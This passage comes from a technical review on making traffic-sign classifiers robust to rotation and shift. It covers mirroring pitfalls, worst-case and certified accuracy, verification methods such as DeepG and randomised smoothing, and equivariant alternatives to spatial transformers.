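A table of classes that the developer dnkirill (2017) posted on GitHub contains the same four left-right pairs. Some signs keep their meaning when rotated. The empty red ring for "no vehicles" looks the same at every angle, the priority-road diamond after every quarter turn, and "no entry" after a half turn. The speed limits are also safe, because none of them becomes another limit upside down. For example, a 60 becomes "09", which is not a sign in GTSRB.

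A camera does not mirror signs, but an unrestricted affine transformer can, because its six parameters can describe a reflection. Training discourages this, since the network would misclassify a mirrored "keep left" sign. A transformer that predicts only an angle, a positive scale and a shift cannot mirror a sign.

### Mirrored and rotated training images

Data augmentation can introduce the same confusion. *Integration of Convolutional Neural Networks in Mobile Applications* (2021) describes a sign-reading app whose developers added 90-degree rotations and mirror images to GTSRB. Unless the labels change too, some images labeled "keep right" will show a "keep left" sign. *Traffic Sign Recognition Dataset and Data Augmentation* (2023) warns against rotating or flipping the signs for left and right turns for this reason.

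In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) tested how mirroring training images affects the recognition of 14 types of sign filmed in Belgium. They randomly flipped the images horizontally, vertically or both, then tested simple classifiers on signs with simulated rain, blur and similar disturbances. Adding the flipped images lowered recognition performance by 6.78%. They suspect that the main cause is the asymmetry of the signs. Only two types, "no left turn" and "no right turn", are close to mirror images of each other, so confusing them can hardly explain the whole loss. Flipped copies of the other signs probably also made the task harder without resembling anything in the test.

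Mirroring is useful if the label changes too. *CeyMo* (2021), a collection of road-marking images, had few left arrows, so it flipped pictures of right arrows and labelled them as left arrows. It did not flip pictures with markings such as "slow" or the bus lane, which lose their meaning when mirrored.

### How much rotation a classifier can safely ignore

A classifier that has only the crop should never treat rotations of 45 degrees or more as harmless, because it could confuse "keep right" with "keep left". When a "keep right" sign leans 45 degrees clockwise, its arrow points straight down, halfway between the directions of the arrows on the two upright signs. Beyond that angle, it looks more like a "keep left" sign leaning counterclockwise.

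A transformer lowers this limit because it can turn the sign the wrong way. If signs lean by up to r degrees and the transformer can turn them by up to r degrees, a sign can reach the classifier rotated by as much as 2r. This must stay below 45 degrees, so r must be less than 22.5. With the 15-degree cap described earlier, a sign that leans by 15 degrees reaches the classifier at no more than 30 degrees, which still leaves the arrow on the correct side. This calculation covers only the geometry of the arrows and does not show that a trained network will classify the sign correctly at 30 degrees.

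Researchers mostly train with angles within this range. *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023) uses a rotation range of 20 degrees on GTSRB. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) reports that rotations of 1 to 30 degrees can help in most image tasks, but calls large rotations unsafe for digits such as 6 and 9. At the upper end of that range, traffic-sign recognition can tolerate only a small error in the correction.

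Horn and Houben (2020), in *Fully Automated Traffic Sign Substitution in Real-World Images for Large-Scale Data Augmentation*, were more cautious. They replaced the signs in GTSRB photographs with artificial ones of other classes, and assumed when estimating a sign's pose that it had hardly rotated in its own plane. For round signs, they added a random rotation of at most 5 degrees. That range covers the roll of a car on an ordinary road, but not the lean of a post after a collision.

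A rotation limit of 15 to 20 degrees either way would cover many leaning posts and stay below the angle at which the arrows become ambiguous. Shifts and changes of size need no such limit, because they do not alter a sign's meaning as long as the whole sign stays inside the crop and large enough to read. A "keep right" disc that has slipped by 90 degrees on its post is outside any sensible range. Its crop shows a "keep left" sign, and only the road layout or the map can reveal the mistake.

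## Testing and proving robustness over a range of rotations and shifts

An average error rate, such as Lin and Lucey's 3.18%, does not show how many signs a network misreads at one or more rotations or shifts in the range. To find out, researchers either search for failures or try to prove that there are none.

### Average, worst-case and certified accuracy

Let G be a stated range of transformations. Let x₁ to xₙ be the test crops, y₁ to yₙ their true classes, and f(gx) the network's prediction after transformation g. Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy are then

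$$A_{\text{avg}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_{g\in G}\big[f(gx_i)=y_i\big],\qquad A_{\text{worst}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{g\in G}\mathbf 1\big[f(gx_i)=y_i\big]$$

where P is the probability for a random g, and the bold 1 equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. A crop that the network misreads at a single angle therefore adds nothing to the worst-case accuracy. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) uses this quantity as its measure of spatial robustness. Certified accuracy is the share of crops for which someone has proved that the prediction is correct for every g in G.

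The range contains infinitely many angles, so they can't all be tested, and the exact worst-case accuracy usually remains unknown. Searching for failures gives an upper bound on it, and proving that crops are classified correctly across the whole range gives a lower bound. If a search finds failures for 200 of 1,000 crops and a proof succeeds for 600 others, the worst-case accuracy lies between 60% and 80%. A better search or a better proof could settle the remaining 200 crops.

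A crop counts as lost if the network misreads it at even one angle or shift. This strict rule makes sense for rotations. A car sees each sign in dozens of frames, but a leaning post tilts the sign by about the same angle, say 12 degrees, in all of them, so an error in one frame may recur in the next. The rule may be too strict for shifts, because the detector's box lands slightly differently in each frame.

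### Searching 775 rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, searched a grid of rotations and shifts. They combined 31 angles, spaced 2 degrees apart from −30 to 30 degrees, with five horizontal and five vertical shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image in each direction, which makes 31 · 5 · 5 = 775 versions of every image. They also tried searches that needed less computation. The table gives the percentage accuracy that ordinarily trained networks retained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet.

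| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random transformation | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Worst of 10 random ones | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 775 on the grid | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

The MNIST network classified 94% of randomly distorted digits correctly, but it misclassified at least one version on the grid for almost three quarters of the digits. Most images failed at only a few grid points, so these failures barely lowered the average accuracy.

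Combining rotations and shifts caused many errors that neither caused alone. On MNIST, accuracy on the grid was 71.0% with rotations alone and 89.8% with shifts alone, so at most 39% of the digits failed at least one of these tests. When rotations and shifts could be combined, 74% failed. More than a third of the digits therefore failed only under a combination, so a sign classifier that passes separate tests for rotation and shift may still fail on a tilted sign in a badly placed bounding box.

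Engstrom and colleagues tested whether some of the accuracy loss came from image content moving out of the frame. They placed the pictures on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cut off, and trained networks on these padded pictures. The grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

The same search on GTSRB's 12,630 test images would take about 9.8 million classifications. Arcos-García and colleagues' network probably takes 4.28 milliseconds per classification, so the search would take about 12 hours. The number of classifications per image grows quickly with finer steps or more parameters. A grid covering rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to 3 pixels either way, in steps of half a degree and half a pixel, has 20,449 points. A coarse grid with five values for each of a homography's eight numbers has 390,625 points.

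### Why searches miss failures

Testing on a grid leaves the rotations and shifts between grid points unchecked. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles at which ImageNet networks failed, the failures were scattered over the range, with correct classifications in between. A network might therefore read a sign correctly at 10 and 12 degrees but misread it at 11, and a grid with 2-degree steps would miss the error.

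Engstrom and colleagues searched for such gaps by following the gradient. They built their rotations and shifts with the spatial transformer's sampler, so they could calculate how the loss changed with the angle and take 200 steps towards higher loss. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the models still classified about as many images correctly after these steps as after a single random transformation. The loss has many small peaks where the search gets stuck, and on MNIST it also has large flat areas where the gradient gives no direction. Localisation networks face a similar difficulty in training.

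Gradient searches can still miss the worst cases. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) tested an aircraft vision system over ranges of camera roll from ±2 to ±30 degrees. A modern gradient attack did no better than random search. GeoRobust, a method that divides the whole range into pieces and searches the promising ones more closely, found worse cases at every range.

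A grid can become a proof if the network's output cannot change too fast. Let m(θ) be the score of the true class minus the highest other score when the sign leans by θ. If m changes by at most L per degree, then for every grid angle θ_k

m(θ) ≥ m(θ_k) − L · |θ − θ_k|

On a grid with 2-degree steps, no angle is more than 1 degree from a grid point. If the margin changes by at most L = 2 per degree and is at least 3 at every grid point, it is at least 1 everywhere, so the network makes no errors between grid points. For a deep network, it is difficult to prove a value of L small enough to be useful. Testing more angles does not prove a value of L, since the output could still jump between the tested angles.

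### A shift of one pixel can change the answer

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) applied one fixed, tiny change to each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, without searching for bad cases, and counted how often the predicted class changed. They tested six networks with four kinds of change, two of which are directly relevant to traffic signs. In the first, they cut a random square out of the photograph, then moved the square by one pixel diagonally. In the second, they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.

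Moving the square changed the prediction for 5% to 14% of the pictures, depending on the network. Moving the shrunken photograph changed it for 11% to 29%. These figures count changed predictions, not errors, and some changes may have corrected a wrong answer. ImageNet has many similar classes, such as breeds of dog, and a prediction can easily flip between them, so a sign classifier with 43 classes would probably change its answer less often. But one pixel is only 0.4% of the width of the pictures in this experiment, while a box that is one pixel off shifts a 20-pixel sign by 5% of its width.

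The cause is aliasing in the layers that shrink the feature maps by keeping only every second value. Suppose a filter responds to a stroke with a single 1, in the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. If the stroke moves one pixel to the left, the 1 moves to the third position. A layer that keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh values loses the 1 before the shift and keeps it after.

Blurring before shrinking, the remedy for aliasing described earlier, helps only partly, because later layers can undo the benefit. Azulay and Weiss give this example:

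| Step | Stroke in place | Stroke one pixel to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 |
| Keep every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 (sum 8) | 1, 6, 1, 0 (sum 8) |
| Set values below 5 to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 (sum 0) | 0, 6, 0, 0 (sum 6) |

The sums agree after the blur, but neural networks also contain steps that set small values to zero, which make the sums differ again. In networks with added blur, shifting the shrunken photographs by one pixel still changed about 15% of the predictions.

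Training on shifted pictures helped mainly with pictures that resembled the training images. Shifting changed hardly any predictions for typical photographs, with the object large and central, but nearly 30% for the least typical ones. GTSRB's crops are all well centred, so a network trained only on them may be less stable on a detector's crops than on the benchmark. A network that never shrinks its feature maps was perfectly stable on CIFAR-10, with about the same accuracy (80%). This takes far more computation on large pictures, but sign crops are small enough that it might be practical.

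### Proof by bounding every pixel

One way to prove robustness is to calculate how dark and how bright each pixel of the crop can become over the whole range, and then how these limits constrain the scores. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduces DeepG, a system based on this idea. Bilinear interpolation changes a pixel's brightness continuously as the picture rotates, so a program cannot check every possible picture, as it could if rotation only copied the nearest pixel and so produced finitely many pictures. DeepG instead encloses each pixel's brightness between two linear functions of the angle.

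The ETH Zurich team works through one pixel of a handwritten digit for rotations between 0 and 45 degrees, or 0 and 0.79 radians. Brightness runs from 0 to 1. The first step samples five angles:

| Angle φ (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

The program then finds the straight line that stays below all five points and as close to them as possible, which here is 1.07 − 0.90 φ. This line is not yet a valid lower limit, because it gives 1.07 at φ = 0 and no pixel can be brighter than 1.

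The second step calculates how far the line can rise above the true curve anywhere in the range, using a limit on how fast the brightness can change. For a pixel 20 pixels from the centre, a turn of 1 degree moves the reading point by 0.35 pixels, so the brightness can change by at most about half the difference between black and white. The program divides the range into pieces, applies this limit in each, and keeps splitting the worst piece until the result is accurate to within 0.02. Here the largest error is 0.08. The third step lowers the line by 0.08 plus the 0.02 tolerance, which gives the valid lower limit 0.97 − 0.90 φ. The upper line is found the same way.

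A second program, the verifier, carries these limits through the network layer by layer. Because the limits are lines, they preserve how pixels change together as the angle θ changes. Suppose two pixels have brightness 0.4 + 0.02 θ and 0.1 + 0.02 θ for θ between 0 and 10 degrees, and a filter subtracts the second from the first. The true result is always 0.3. A verifier that stores only the ranges, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.3, computes a range of 0.1 to 0.5. This excess width builds up over many layers.

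The proof succeeds if the lower limit on the true class's score is above the upper limit on every other class's score. If it isn't, the network may actually misclassify the sign somewhere in the range, or the limits may just be too loose. Dividing the range into smaller pieces and proving each one separately tightens the limits.

In *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues from Airbus and the French research centre ONERA replaced DeepG's step-by-step calculations with formulas that a graphics card can evaluate for all pixels at once. They ran both versions on the first 100 test images of each collection.

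| Images and range | Size of pieces | Correct without rotation | Certified | DeepG, time per image | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30° either way | 6° | 98% | 86% | 48 s | 1.1 s |
| MNIST, 30° either way | 1° | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.4 s |
| CIFAR-10, 10° either way | 1° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 s | 7.6 s |

DeepG ran on an ordinary processor, so part of the speedup over it comes from the hardware. In the second row, the proof succeeded for every digit that the network originally read correctly. The worst-case accuracy on these 100 digits within this range is therefore exactly 98%. On CIFAR-10, it is between 65% and 74%.

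*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) follows the brightness curve more closely by using several connected lines per pixel. With 6-degree pieces on MNIST, this method certified 91% of images, compared with 86% for the single lines of Cohen and colleagues, but it took 28 seconds per image. Single lines with 1-degree pieces did better than either. Larger images remain hard to certify. On a reduced version of ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 18% of the images for rotations up to 5 degrees.

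### Proof by voting over random rotations

Randomised smoothing avoids following limits through the network. The software turns the crop by many random angles, classifies each version and reports the class with the most votes. The angles follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, showed that, if successive rotations simply added up, the winning class would stay the same for every rotation smaller than

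$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here p_A is the winner's share of the votes, p_B is the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

Suppose that σ is 10 degrees and that 93.3% of the votes are for "80" and the rest for "30". Then r is 15 degrees. In the worst case, all the votes for "30" come from angles above 15 degrees. If the sign itself leans by 15 degrees in that direction, the random angles centre on 15 degrees, and half of the votes go to "30". With any smaller lean, "80" still has a majority.

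The method uses only the network's predictions, so it works with networks of any design and size. But the software estimates each class's share of the vote from a limited number of votes, so the certificate holds only with a stated probability, which was 99% in the experiments of Fischer and colleagues. The certificate also covers the result of the vote, not a single prediction by the network, so a car would have to run the vote for every crop.

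Fischer and colleagues used σ = 30 degrees for their digits and photographs. That is too large for traffic signs, because 13% of the random angles would exceed 45 degrees, beyond which "keep right" starts to look like "keep left". With σ = 10 degrees, such angles practically never occur.

*TSS* (2020) extends the principle to other changes by using random transformations of the same type as the change being certified against, such as random blur for blur. *GSmooth* (2022) notes that both methods are limited to changes with a simple mathematical form, such as rotations and shifts.

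### Why two rotations of a picture do not equal one

The formula for r assumes that turning a picture by 10 degrees and then by another 10 gives the same result as turning it once by 20. For a picture made of pixels this is false. The effect is easiest to see with shifts along a single row:

- Original row: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0
- Shifted right by half a pixel: 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0
- Shifted by another half pixel: 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25
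- Original shifted once by a whole pixel: 0, 0, 0, 1, 0

Each step averages neighbouring pixels, so two steps blur the row more than one, and shifting it back doesn't restore the original. Rotations have the same effects and also cut off the corners.

Interpolation makes each pixel's brightness follow a curve with kinks, so the straight lines used as pixel bounds need a correction. In a car, the software receives a crop x′ that may already show a tilted sign. A proof that the prediction for x′ holds for every further rotation up to 15 degrees does not cover the upright picture x, because interpolation means that rotating x′ back gives only a blurred copy of x.

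Fischer and colleagues repair the smoothing proof by measuring this error. They calculate an upper limit, E, on the distance between a picture rotated twice and the same picture after the single equivalent rotation. In the example above, this distance (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences) is 0.61. They then add a second vote, over copies with random noise, to make the inner classifier insensitive to any pixel change up to size E. With 200 rotated versions of each digit and 10,000 noisy copies of each version, one certificate takes about two million classifications.

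They certified 85% of MNIST digits for rotations up to 30 degrees. On ten broad classes from ImageNet, they certified between 50% and 61% of pictures, depending on the limit E. On the full ImageNet, they certified between 6% and 12%, with an underlying network that was only 38% accurate. To save time, they estimated E for both ImageNet tests from ten random angles per picture instead of calculating it for the whole range. They state that these certificates formally hold only against randomly chosen rotations.

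One method uses only the rotated crop to work out every original picture that could have produced it. For one pixel of a digit rotated by an unknown angle between 23 and 26 degrees, it narrowed the original brightness to between 0.73 and 1. Because this is slow, a second method uses a single limit E for a whole collection of digits, which held for at least 99% of them. In a test on 100 digits rotated by the worst angles found up to 30 degrees, the second method certified for 91 that the answer was correct and the same as for the original.

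### What one certificate covers

A hypothetical certificate for a traffic sign might guarantee that a particular network classifies a particular crop as "80" at every rotation from −5 to 5 degrees, with bilinear interpolation and black corners. The guarantee applies only to that network, crop, range of angles, interpolation method and corner fill.

| Part of the certificate | What it leaves open |
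|---|---|
| This crop | Other signs, and the next frame of the same sign |
| This network | The same design after another round of training |
| Every rotation from −5 to 5 degrees | A lean of 6 degrees, or one of 3 degrees with a shift |
| Bilinear interpolation, black corners | Other ways of turning the picture |
| The predicted class is the same | Whether the sign is really an 80 |

The certificate covers images that software makes by rotating the whole crop, background included, and interpolating the pixels. When a real signpost leans, the camera photographs a tilted sign against an upright background. The two kinds of image are similar, but the proof does not extend to the photographs.

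The last row covers the easiest way to misread a certificate. If the network classifies a 30 sign as an 80 at every angle, the certificate for "80" is still valid. Checking that the class is right requires a label, so certified accuracy is measured on labelled test images, and signs on the road have no labels. Even a certified accuracy of 98% on a test set is only an estimate for signs the car has not yet encountered, and it is a good estimate only if the test set resembles those signs.

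### Certified results on traffic signs

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares programs that try to prove properties of given networks. Its GTSRB task appears to concern pixel noise, where every pixel may change independently by up to a small amount ε. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) cite the competition's reports for robustness to such noise and describe their work as the first test of the competition's networks against changes of perspective.

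A proof that a classifier is robust to pixel noise is of little use for tilted signs. Moving a black stroke by half a pixel can change the brightness at its edge by 0.5. A noise bound of ε = 0.5 would allow this change, but it would also allow every image to be turned into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then tell the images apart. Engstrom and colleagues also tested an MNIST network trained to resist pixel noise. Their grid of rotations and shifts reduced its accuracy to 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network.

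Durand and colleagues, from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, took 100 images from each collection and simulated turning the camera by up to 5 degrees about each of three axes, or shifting it by up to 1 metre in each of three directions. For each motion they derived the homography, bounded each pixel's brightness above and below with connected straight lines, as the 2024 method does, and passed these bounds to a verifier. The table shows the share of images certified for the three rotations.

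| Motion, 0 to 5 degrees | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (the picture turns) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (left or right) | 25% | 7% | 0% |

On GTSRB, the result was also 0% for all three translations. This seems to be the only published attempt to certify GTSRB classifiers against geometric changes, and it certified no signs, even for a roll of at most 5 degrees.

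A certified accuracy of 0% does not show that the networks misread every sign, because certified accuracy is only a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. On GTSRB, the verifier timed out without a verdict in 178 cases. The counterexamples it did find lay within the limits for each pixel, but perhaps no camera motion could produce them. The team also verified the 5-degree range as a single piece. On MNIST, they certified 76% of the digits for a yaw of up to 1 degree, 25% for up to 5 degrees and none for up to 10. They describe splitting the range into smaller pieces as the usual remedy.

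The networks are probably part of the reason, since Durand and colleagues point out that the competition's GTSRB networks are fragile even under pixel noise. Filling the corners with mirrored parts of the image instead of black made no difference. A grid search on the same networks would show how many signs really fail. Stronger networks might do better, but nobody seems to have published a certificate for the 99.71% network or any other strong sign classifier.

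### Networks that contain a spatial transformer

No published method appears to have certified a network with a spatial transformer against rotation or shift. Certification is difficult because the module's sampling points depend on the input.

In DeepG, the input image is known exactly and only the rotation angle is unknown. With a spatial transformer, the crop's pixel values are uncertain because the sign may be rotated, and so are the points where the sampler reads them, because the localisation network's output changes with the rotation. If the verifier can only bound the shift θ₁₃ to within 0.05 of some value, each sampling point in a 48-pixel crop can be off by up to 1.2 pixels in either direction. Near the edge of a digit, the corrected pixel could then be black or white, so its bounds are useless.

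The verifier also has to track how the transformer's correction depends on the sign's rotation. Suppose a sign is rotated by an unknown angle of up to 15 degrees either way, and the transformer turns it back by exactly that angle. The corrected sign is always upright, but a verifier that stores only the range of each angle has to allow for a remaining tilt of up to 30 degrees. The transformer therefore makes the proof harder even though it makes recognition easier. Linear bounds could preserve part of this dependence, as could splitting the range of rotations into very small pieces.

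*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) addresses part of the problem. It certifies a network that predicts the angle of a rotated digit, as a localisation network does. The certificate bounds how far small changes to the pixels can move the predicted angle. The network does not feed a sampler or classifier, and the evaluation averages over only ten test digits.

A proof could also ignore what the localisation network has learned and rely only on the 15-degree cap described earlier. For signs that lean by at most 15 degrees, it would be enough to prove that the classifier alone is correct up to 30 degrees, with some allowance for the second interpolation. But the classifier would have to meet a stricter requirement than it would without a transformer, so this proof could not show any benefit from straightening the sign.

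Randomised smoothing is the most direct option because it needs only the network's predictions. The certificate would apply to the vote over rotated and noisy copies, and the localisation network would also have to handle the noise. Fischer and colleagues used two million classifications for a digit. At 4.28 milliseconds per crop, the network of Arcos-García and colleagues would need more than two hours per sign to do the same. That is feasible for a few hundred test signs on several graphics cards, but too slow for a moving car.

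## Alternatives to spatial transformers

A spatial transformer makes a sign classifier harder to certify, and its predictions are not guaranteed to be correct. Engineers can also make a classifier tolerate tilted and shifted signs by changing the training images, changing the classifier's layers, or restricting how a network predicts the sign's angle.

### Data augmentation

Data augmentation, which here means training on randomly rotated and shifted crops, works with any network and adds no computing time in the car. But it takes up some of the network's capacity. *Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs* (2017) points out that an ordinary network has to learn explicitly how its features change with rotation.

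Augmentation does not guarantee robustness to rotation, even within the chosen range of angles, because training covers only a sample of them. Outside that range, the network can fail badly. In *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models*, Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested it on each photograph at eight angles, 45 degrees apart. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

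| Rotations in training | Upright pictures | Average over eight positions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10° either way | 91.0 | 44.9 |
| Up to 180° either way | 84.6 | 81.0 |

Excluding the upright position, the first network got only about 38% of pictures right across the other seven. Training on all angles removed most of this weakness but lowered accuracy on upright pictures by six percentage points. Traffic-sign recognition doesn't need training on such a wide range of angles.

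Ordinary augmentation rewards the correct class at each angle separately. Fanny Yang, Zuowen Wang and Christina Heinze-Deml, in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, also penalised differences between the scores for a picture x and a transformed copy x′:

$$L=-\log p_y(x)+\lambda\sum_c p_c(x')\log\frac{p_c(x')}{p_c(x)}$$

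Here y is the true class, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a network choosing only between "80" and "30" gives "80" a score of 0.9 for the upright crop and 0.6 for the tilted one. Both predictions are right, but the sum is 0.31. It is zero only when all the scores match, so training pulls the two scores together.

### Anti-aliased downsampling

Anti-aliased downsampling applies the blur described earlier before each layer that keeps only every second value of a feature map. With the blur, moving a stroke by one pixel doesn't change the sum of the remaining values, but this holds only until the next step that sets small values to zero.

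The blur adds little computation and has no weights to train. A 5-by-5 blur takes 25 multiplications per value, compared with 576 for an ordinary 3-by-3 filter that reads 64 feature maps. But Azulay and Weiss found that the blur does not make a network fully stable on general photographs, and nobody seems to have published a similar measurement for traffic signs. The blur also does not help with rotation.

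### Group-equivariant networks

A spatial transformer between layers cannot undo a rotation because the responses end up in the wrong feature maps. In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016), Taco Cohen and Max Welling designed layers in which rotation moves responses between maps in a known way. The simplest version applies every filter in four copies, each turned by another 90 degrees. If the crop turns by 90 degrees, each copy's response appears in the next copy's map, with the fourth copy's response appearing in the first copy's map. The filters in the next layer read all four maps and also have four copies. At the end, the network can take the maximum over the copies, which doesn't depend on their order, so its output is invariant to quarter turns.

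Cohen and Welling describe the extra computation as negligible, which holds if the total number of feature maps stays the same. An ordinary layer that turns 64 maps into 64 new ones with 3-by-3 filters has 64 · 64 · 9 = 36,864 weights and needs the same number of multiplications at each position. A group layer with 16 filters, each used in four rotations, also produces 64 maps and needs as many multiplications, but has only 9,216 weights. Getting back to 36,864 weights takes 32 filters per layer, which requires four times as many multiplications. With n rotations, matching the number of weights multiplies the computation by n.

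Quarter turns are useless for a post that leans by 10 degrees. A network with 64 rotations has steps of 5.6 degrees, but most of its filters no longer fit the pixel grid, and rotating them by interpolation introduces errors. Steerable filters reduce this problem because they combine a few basic patterns that describe every angle. For example, a filter that measures how brightness changes in direction α is

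$$G_\alpha=\cos\alpha\;G_x+\sin\alpha\;G_y$$

where G_x and G_y measure the change from left to right and from top to bottom.

### Learned canonicalisation

Canonicalisation means bringing every input to its canonical pose before classification. A spatial transformer attempts this too. Kaba, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions*, proposed predicting the pose with a network that is equivariant by design. Let h(x) be the rotation that this network predicts for a crop x, and let f be any classifier. The whole system computes

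φ(x) = f(h(x)⁻¹ x)

Equivariance means that h(gx) = g h(x) for every rotation g. It follows that

$$\begin{aligned}\varphi(gx)&=f\big(h(gx)^{-1}gx\big)=f\big((g\,h(x))^{-1}gx\big)\\&=f\big(h(x)^{-1}g^{-1}gx\big)=f\big(h(x)^{-1}x\big)=\varphi(x)\end{aligned}$$

This holds for any f and for every crop, including signs unlike any in the training set. The predicted pose need not be upright. If h always leaves a particular 80 sign leaning by 30 degrees, the classifier still receives the same picture each time, though it may misread it every time.

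A spatial transformer fits the same formula, but its localisation network is unconstrained. Training may make h(gx) approximate g h(x) for familiar signs and angles, but nothing enforces this for others, so the second equals sign in the first line is not justified. Kaba and colleagues therefore regard spatial transformers as closer to regularisers, which only encourage a property during training.

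*Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) shows how to build an equivariant h from an ordinary network. The method rotates the crop to each of n evenly spaced angles, scores each version with a small network, and uses the best score to determine the pose. If the sign rotates by one step, the same n images shift one place along the list, so the predicted pose also shifts by one step. The method requires n passes through the small network and one through the classifier.

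Kaba and colleagues used a group-equivariant network with only three layers to predict the pose. They tested it on MNIST digits rotated by arbitrary angles.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Plain network | 4.90 |
| Plain network, trained on rotated copies | 3.30 |
| Group-equivariant network, 4 rotations | 2.36 |
| Group-equivariant network, 64 rotations | 2.28 |
| Canonicalisation, 4 rotations | 2.41 |
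| Canonicalisation, 64 rotations | 1.99 |

The group-equivariant networks in the table have about as many parameters as the canonicalising network. Their running time grew with the number of rotations, while the canonicalising network's stayed nearly constant. The comparison does not include a spatial transformer.

Equivariance alone does not produce a useful pose. An untrained pose network is just as equivariant as a trained one, but using one with four rotations gave an error of 3.91%. It treats each image of a digit consistently but may leave one 4 upright and another on its side.

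Mondal and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the pose network's predictions were still spread over the full circle after training on class labels. Because nearly all the training pictures are upright, they added the penalty −log p₀ to the loss, where p₀ is the probability that the pose network assigns to "no rotation". They also added a pose network to Segment Anything, a large pretrained model that outlines objects. This made the model equivariant to quarter turns and added 0.3% to its parameters and 7.3% to its computing time.

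### Where the guarantees end

The proof requires the rotations to form a group, so combining any two must give another rotation in the set. The full set of rotations and the four quarter turns both meet this requirement, but rotations of up to 15 degrees do not, because two of them can add up to 30. However, a classifier that is exactly invariant to all rotations or to quarter turns cannot distinguish "keep right" from "keep left" on a tight crop. Limiting the search to 15 degrees avoids this problem, but the proof no longer applies. For example, if the pose network's standard pose for an 80 sign leans 5 degrees to the left, a sign that leans 12 degrees to the right would need a 17-degree turn, which exceeds the limit.

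Symmetric signs are a smaller problem. The priority-road diamond looks the same after a quarter turn g, so gx = x. Equivariance would then require h(x) = g h(x), which is impossible. Kaba et al. and Lindner et al. both relax this condition to allow any of the equivalent poses, since the classifier receives the same picture from each.

The predicted pose can also change abruptly. If two angles score almost equally, a slight change in brightness can change which one scores higher and rotate the corrected image by a large angle. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) proposes using the classifier to select the pose and shows that this method is continuous.

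The pixel grid weakens all of these guarantees. Only quarter turns and mirror flips move every pixel exactly onto another. Even for these, the guarantees can fail inside a network if a layer keeps every second value in a row of even length. In a row of 48, the layer keeps positions 1, 3, 5 and so on, but after a half turn these positions hold the values it dropped before. A row of 47 avoids this problem.

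Rotating an image by an angle that is not a multiple of 90° requires interpolation and cuts off the corners of the crop. With canonicalisation, the CIFAR-10 network of Mondal and colleagues was 83.1% accurate on upright pictures and 82.9% accurate on average over the eight positions. Exact invariance would make these figures equal. Such errors seem to matter little on average, but a proof has to allow for them. Cohen and Welling note that shifts are exact only "up to edge-effects", because part of the sign may leave the crop and the filters near the border receive artificial values.

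### The same augmentation for every network

Yang and colleagues compared several of these methods on digits cut from photographs of house numbers. For each digit, they searched the same kind of grid as Engstrom and colleagues did, with rotations up to 30 degrees. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs. They trained all networks on shifted images, and those in the last two columns also on rotated ones.

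| Network | Worst case, no rotations in training | Worst case, rotations in training | Unaltered images, rotations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 18.9 | 82.6 | 94.0 |
| Spatial transformer | 36.7 | 79.3 | 95.6 |
| Equivariant transformer | 13.2 | 84.2 | 95.6 |
| Group-equivariant, quarter turns and mirror images | 25.1 | 84.9 | 95.1 |
| Plain, with consistency penalty | – | 90.7 | 96.2 |

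When neither network was trained on rotated images, adding a spatial transformer nearly doubled worst-case accuracy. Training on rotated images helped far more, and when both networks were trained this way, the plain one had the higher worst-case accuracy. These results contradict the claim in *Traffic Sign Classification Using Deep Inception Based Convolutional Networks* that a spatial transformer makes hand-made rotations and shifts of the training images unnecessary.

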